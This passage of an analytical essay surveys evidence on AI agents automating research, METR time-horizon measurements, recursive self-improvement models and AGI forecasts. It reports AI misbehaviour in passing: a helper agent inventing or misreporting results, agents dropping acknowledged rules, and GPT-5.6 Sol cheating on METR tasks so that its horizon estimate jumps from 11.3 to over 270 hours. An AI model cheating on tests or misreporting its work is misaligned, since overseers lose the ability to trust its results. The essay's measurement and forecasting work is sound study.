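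A more favourable measure of research judgement comes from Anthropic, which in June 2026 compared models' choices of the next step in a research session with the choices people had made. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Both this result and Kirgis and colleagues' can be right, because a comparison of single steps would not reveal a failure to start over. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment often made sensible small changes of direction, such as adding a check that a reviewer had asked for, but they never started again with a different approach.

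### Checking its own results

An agent needs to recognise poor work before it can replace it. Kirgis and colleagues had each agent send its drafts to three AI reviewing tools and to a second agent that saw only the finished paper. The second agent never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that human graders later named, including hand-picked examples and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The researchers found five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result, and the main agents had detected all five. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to withdraw attractive claims that their experiments did not support.

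However, they made poor use of the criticism, and knowing that a paper was weak did not help them write a better one. When a review attacked the whole design, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also relied too much on the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

If models judge research better than they produce it, their judgements could serve as scores for reinforcement learning, and Kirgis and colleagues think this could bring quick progress. But both papers the agent reviewed were bad, so the researchers cannot tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. Having it review the original authors' papers too would help settle this.

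### How much research AI systems do

The companies have evidence from many more projects, though outsiders cannot examine it. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of what went wrong in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment involved work that was not well defined. The next stage, an automated AI researcher, would also set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

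People still help with many of the intern's tasks. Of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading this as the number of researchers the agents could replace, because it measures how much work people give the agents. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment still adds a day to the agents' total.

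Anthropic instead measures how much of its own work Claude does. In June 2026 it announced that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it published an index of who leads its research and development on AI models, with Claude leading 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to CityNews, leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in their judgement could affect the whole series. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and it covers ordinary projects instead of test problems.

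The 80% figure for code is much easier to misread. Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* that building a model takes engineering and research. Writing code is mainly part of the engineering. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, 40 of them spent writing code. If an agent writes 80% of the code without taking any human time, 68 hours remain, and the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Reviewing the agent's code then takes up some of the saved time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

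### Learning that lasts

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks for storing long-term memories, which include remembering a story after a delay and continuing to follow a user's corrections in later sessions. A model in use relies on its scaffold for long-term memory, and Reynolds regards large context windows and outside storage as ways to fake persistence.

That seems too strict for an agent, since an agent includes its scaffold, and people also rely on notes. The more serious problem is that notes may preserve facts but not skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at Epoch AI in which three leading models played a complicated board game 30 times. The models could write down what they had learned after each game, but their play did not improve. A person would normally be much better after 30 games.

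For a coding agent, this means a hundred repairs to the same program may not make the next one easier. The agent can read its notes about the earlier repairs, but it has to work out again what they imply. Changing the weights would avoid this, but the model trained with SEAL forgot older material as it learned new material.

### Reliability over long work

Agents can now work for days, but they still manage long projects badly. Both Opus agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment left more than half of their money for model calls unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

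The Opus agents also stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. One never used a review the researchers had bought for it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect the agents lost track of these rules when the scaffold summarised older text.

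Part of the cause may be that models learned about time from people. A person needs days to revise a paper many times, while an agent can do it in hours, and the agents did not seem to account for this. Better scaffolds might help with budgets and page limits, since an ordinary program can count dollars and pages. But when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single run, and the main problems remained.

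Office work also tests reliability, because a mistake in one step can spoil the rest. According to OpenAI figures reported by Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business procedures. Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Unfamiliar settings

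Coding models have seen huge amounts of code, so a high coding score is weak evidence of how well they cope with something new. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small games the system has never seen. The system receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers solve nearly all of the games.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Business Standard explains that the model was the same both times and the difference comes from the software around it. ARC Prize's standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies play under the same conditions. The other setup uses an adapter for OpenAI's model that keeps the reasoning between moves. If Astra works out on move 5 that blue tiles open doors, it still has that conclusion on move 6 with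 the adapter, but may have to work it out again in the standard setup.

The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its competitors, but the higher one is better evidence of what an agent built on Astra can do, since a person playing the games also remembers what they have just tried. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The 37-point gap also shows how much a scaffold can matter, even for one of the strongest models.

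### The dispute over Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Brockman was predicting a later judgement, so nobody can check the claim yet. Astra's gains in operating computers and learning new games support it, because the Charter requires both breadth and autonomy. But Astra's score of 41.4% on business procedures is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

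ARC Prize called Astra the best model it had ever tested but did not accept the conclusion. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes its president, Greg Kamradt, as writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had announced when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most work.

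Other measurements differ on how large an advance Astra was. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis revised the index a few days after the launch, and Astra then tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. The ranking of the leading models evidently depends a good deal on which tests go into the average.

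By 7 September, the Spanish newspaper Expansión had reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. Astra's success in games it had never seen is evidence against a strong version of this view, though those games are much simpler than most real situations. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, also requires a system to get full marks for storing long-term memories.

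In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In talks in 2023, he had argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, so an answer becomes less likely to be correct with every token. Like the pⁿ estimate for tracing a program, this argument assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but coding agents routinely read error messages and revise their work. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. Success at coding does not answer that objection, but the model car task in Metaculus's criteria would test it.

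Karpathy's doubts come from building such systems. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away. He said agents could not remember what someone had told them and had been little help in writing nanochat, his small chatbot program. They kept defaulting to the standard solution where he had deliberately chosen another. By January 2026, he reported agents were doing about 80% of his coding. That largely answers his complaint about their usefulness, but an agent with fixed weights still has to read its notes to recover what someone told it yesterday.

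## How soon the missing abilities might appear

Most benchmarks are a poor basis for long-range forecasts because models soon reach the top of the scale, developers write a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR created a common scale by measuring tasks by how long they take a person. Many forecasts of AGI and of automated AI research now rely on the resulting "time horizons", although these cover mainly software work.

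### From task times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the result is two hours.
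3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.

In a simple form, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how steeply the curve falls. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at tasks that take a person half an hour, 50% at two hours and 20% at eight. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

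An agent with a horizon of about two hours has an even chance, on average, of solving a two-hour task, but its chances vary widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model solved about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours on every attempt, and failed another third every time. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, so someone who knew the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

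The table gives METR's figures for some leading models. The first four figures date from January 2026, before a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
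| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's value is higher here than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR changed the set of tasks in between.

### Beyond sixteen hours

METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. At that length, the estimate depends on small differences in how often an agent solves the longest tasks. Suppose those tasks take 16 hours and k is 1. An agent that solves 40% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% raises the horizon from 144 hours to 304.

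Cheating can make a much larger difference than that. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust. The lower estimate is probably too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, but the higher estimate includes tasks that the model passed only by cheating.

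### Competing doubling times

Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the period and the tasks. Over the whole series since 2019, it doubled about every 196 days. Since 2024, it doubled every 109 days on METR's older tasks and every 89 days on the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. The UK AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic also put it at about four months.

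These differences shift the forecast by as much as a year. A person works about 167 hours a month, and getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach a month-long horizon in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubles every 4.2 months, and in January 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. METR could not confirm any of these dates with its tasks.

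It is also unclear why growth became faster. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three, including METR's horizon. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a single jump between them and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. This suggests that much of the speed-up came from one new way of training models rather than from a steady increase driven by AI's own help with research.

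### When progress feeds on itself

In Good's argument, each machine designs a better one. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Let T be the time the first gain in ability takes. Suppose each gain makes research s times as fast, and the next gain takes d times as much research. After n gains, the next one takes

T × (d/s)ⁿ.

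Progress accelerates if s is greater than d and slows if it is smaller. The table shows how many months each of five gains takes if the first takes a year and s is 1.5.

| Conditions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain takes 1.2 times as much research | 12.0 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Each gain takes 1.5 times as much research | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
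| Each gain takes 1.8 times as much research | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
| 1.2 times as much, but AI speeds up only half of the work | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 14.9 |

If the pattern in the first row continued forever, infinitely many gains would fit into 60 months. Some limit would have to set in before then, and the last row shows one possibility. AI makes the thinking and programming faster each time, but the experiments take as long as before, so they eventually take up most of the time. A company could shorten them by buying more processors until it ran out of money, chips or electricity.

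Automating research could produce a large burst of progress even without a runaway feedback loop. Growth models often describe the strength of this feedback with a number, r, which is roughly how many times ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation with r at 0.7, in which the first year after full automation brought 3.5 years' worth of progress with no increase in computing power. Later gains would take increasingly long, but the systems would already be far more capable by then.

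Two METR researchers and seven other economists examine such models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they summarise in a METR note (2026). They assess whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", and are least certain how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI models become more capable. An acceleration could fade for lack of data or computing power, or because the AI models improve at AI research and little else. The economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their parameter estimates very loose.

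Nathan Lambert expects AI progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models will become central to their own development, but argues that adding more agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

### From faster work to faster progress

A company can measure how much code its researchers write more easily than how much they discover. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but other METR staff disagreed.

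The argument depends on how far code can substitute for other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time programming, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if programming took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and use only twice as much code. Eight times as much code therefore means either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the new code is worth less. A reply to Kwa gives an example of the second case: a team tries out more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

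Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers' labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. The same figure results if AI makes four-sevenths of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. On that assumption, even infinitely fast labour would make progress at most 2.33 times as fast.

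### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been near 1.3 or 3 times.

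The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Starting in October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate included unreleased models, one of which Anthropic finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

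Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. On thezvi, Mowshowitz raises the related possibility that Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic had previously trailed on Epoch AI's index, but its Claude Fable 5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

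METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. At twice the old pace, each year brings an extra year of progress, about ten months of which would be due to AI. Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people, not through agents working on their own.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said that Anthropic's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains from AI than field experiments do. Still, the polls are consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI makes four-sevenths of the work 12 times as fast and the rest is no faster, the whole goes 2.1 times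 as fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

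The data fit the feedback argument, but they also fit a single jump to a faster but constant pace. Researchers would have to see whether the pace doubles again to tell the two apart. METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. Yet *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that in the company's November tests GPT-6.2 Astra shortened the training of a small language model by 43% on average, compared with 15% for Sol. That task has a defined metric to improve, however, so a better score on it does not show that the models have improved at research in general.

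### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold for risks from automated research is "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a figure of 1.97.

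Anthropic's later system cards gave lower estimates, a factor of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models. None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the company's factor is above or below two.

METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment, saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis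 of where it stood.

A threshold based on AECI may also miss the abilities that matter most for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Mowshowitz discusses an internal model that Anthropic described as a noticeable improvement for internal use, although it scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, about a month's progress. He suspects that Anthropic had not trained it for the wide range of skills the index covers.

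### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning an AI that can automate all coding and matches the best human AI researcher in research judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, when they expect AGI. FRI's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares these forecasts with those from Metaculus and with dates from people who run AI companies.

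| Source and date | Milestone | Expected date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median July 2027; 65% by the end of 2027 | Recent pace continues, with no major deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | 2027 | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2026 | Fully automated model improvement | Perhaps 2026, no later than 2027 | None given |
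| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| FRI, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 for superforecasters, 2050 for experts | AGI arrives before 2100 |

therandomarchivist reports the forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Clark, and CityNews reports Musk's dates. The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward mainly because of METR's investigation at Anthropic. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had considered 2028 more likely than 2027 and had doubted that AI would learn which experiments are worth running. He changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement. Performance on one of its measures had recently doubled about every three months, but doubling took 14.6 months on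 another, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. The case for 2027 therefore depends a good deal on which measure is more relevant.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Metaculus's two questions have about the same number of forecasters, but their dates are four years apart because the second has harder requirements, such as assembling a model car. FRI's definition is stricter still, because its date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. An AI could become a superhuman researcher in 2027 and still be worse than good lawyers or managers at their jobs for years.

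The FRI dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them look earlier. The experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and their median date if that happens was 2050. These figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. AI Futures instead leaves a deliberate slowdown out of its forecast, but Anthropic has said it would slow or pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

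Other differences are real disagreements. The AI Futures Project titled its update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, so it does not expect decades to pass between an automated researcher and general ability. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 must think either that automated research will come much later or that it will not quickly solve everything else. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That answer does not show how likely they thought this was or when they expected it.

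Two statements by Google's leaders, both reported by therandomarchivist, need the same care with definitions. On 14 October 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. Brin explained that he meant researchers and models working together, which is much less than the fully autonomous process that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June that it was "not there yet".

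### How earlier forecasts fared

Several recent forecasts underestimated the pace of technical progress. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, would have taken the time horizon from one hour in February 2025 to about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In 2025, Second Thoughts called METR's trend evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That conclusion now looks weaker, but Second Thoughts' warning that the time horizon doesn't measure AGI still holds.

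Estimates of AI's effect on research were also low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Redwood's best guess was that AI made researchers' labour about 1.55 times as fast. The same post said that if AI made labour four times as fast, progress would run at 1.75 times the old pace, and the median time until AI matched people at AI research would fall from five years to perhaps two and a half. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, which already meets Redwood's condition for much shorter timelines.

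This record does not show that the earliest dates are right. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was only the single most likely year for Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, though readers often took the title as the group's central forecast. His median was 2028, and some of his colleagues' medians were in the early 2030s. By August 2025 he had moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029, and the group has now returned to 2027. Shifts of two years in either direction within 15 months suggest that the most recent forecast should have a wide margin of error too.

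FRI has acknowledged a similar problem with its panel, saying that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. However, a forecaster who is wrong about benchmarks can still be right about AGI if the remaining occupations turn out to be much harder to automate than benchmark tasks.

### Output and self-understanding

Time horizons, AECI and the share of research that AI leads all measure what a system can produce. An agent with a month-long horizon might find most faults in a scaffold and still know no more about its own weights than an outsider with the same tools. TasteVal comes closer to measuring understanding, because choosing a good experiment requires some idea of what it will show, but the experiments don't have to be about the model itself.

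The weight-editing results are direct evidence about self-understanding, but they cover only a few months and a few easily measured faults. There are too few of them to estimate a doubling time. A forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 therefore does not imply that models will be able to explain themselves by then.

Self-understanding may even become harder as models complete longer tasks without written reasoning, because that work leaves no log for an agent to read when it looks for the cause of a mistake. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete this way, using 43 benchmarks. It found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and a doubling about once a year since 2019. The researchers' median forecast was that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s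 no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks.
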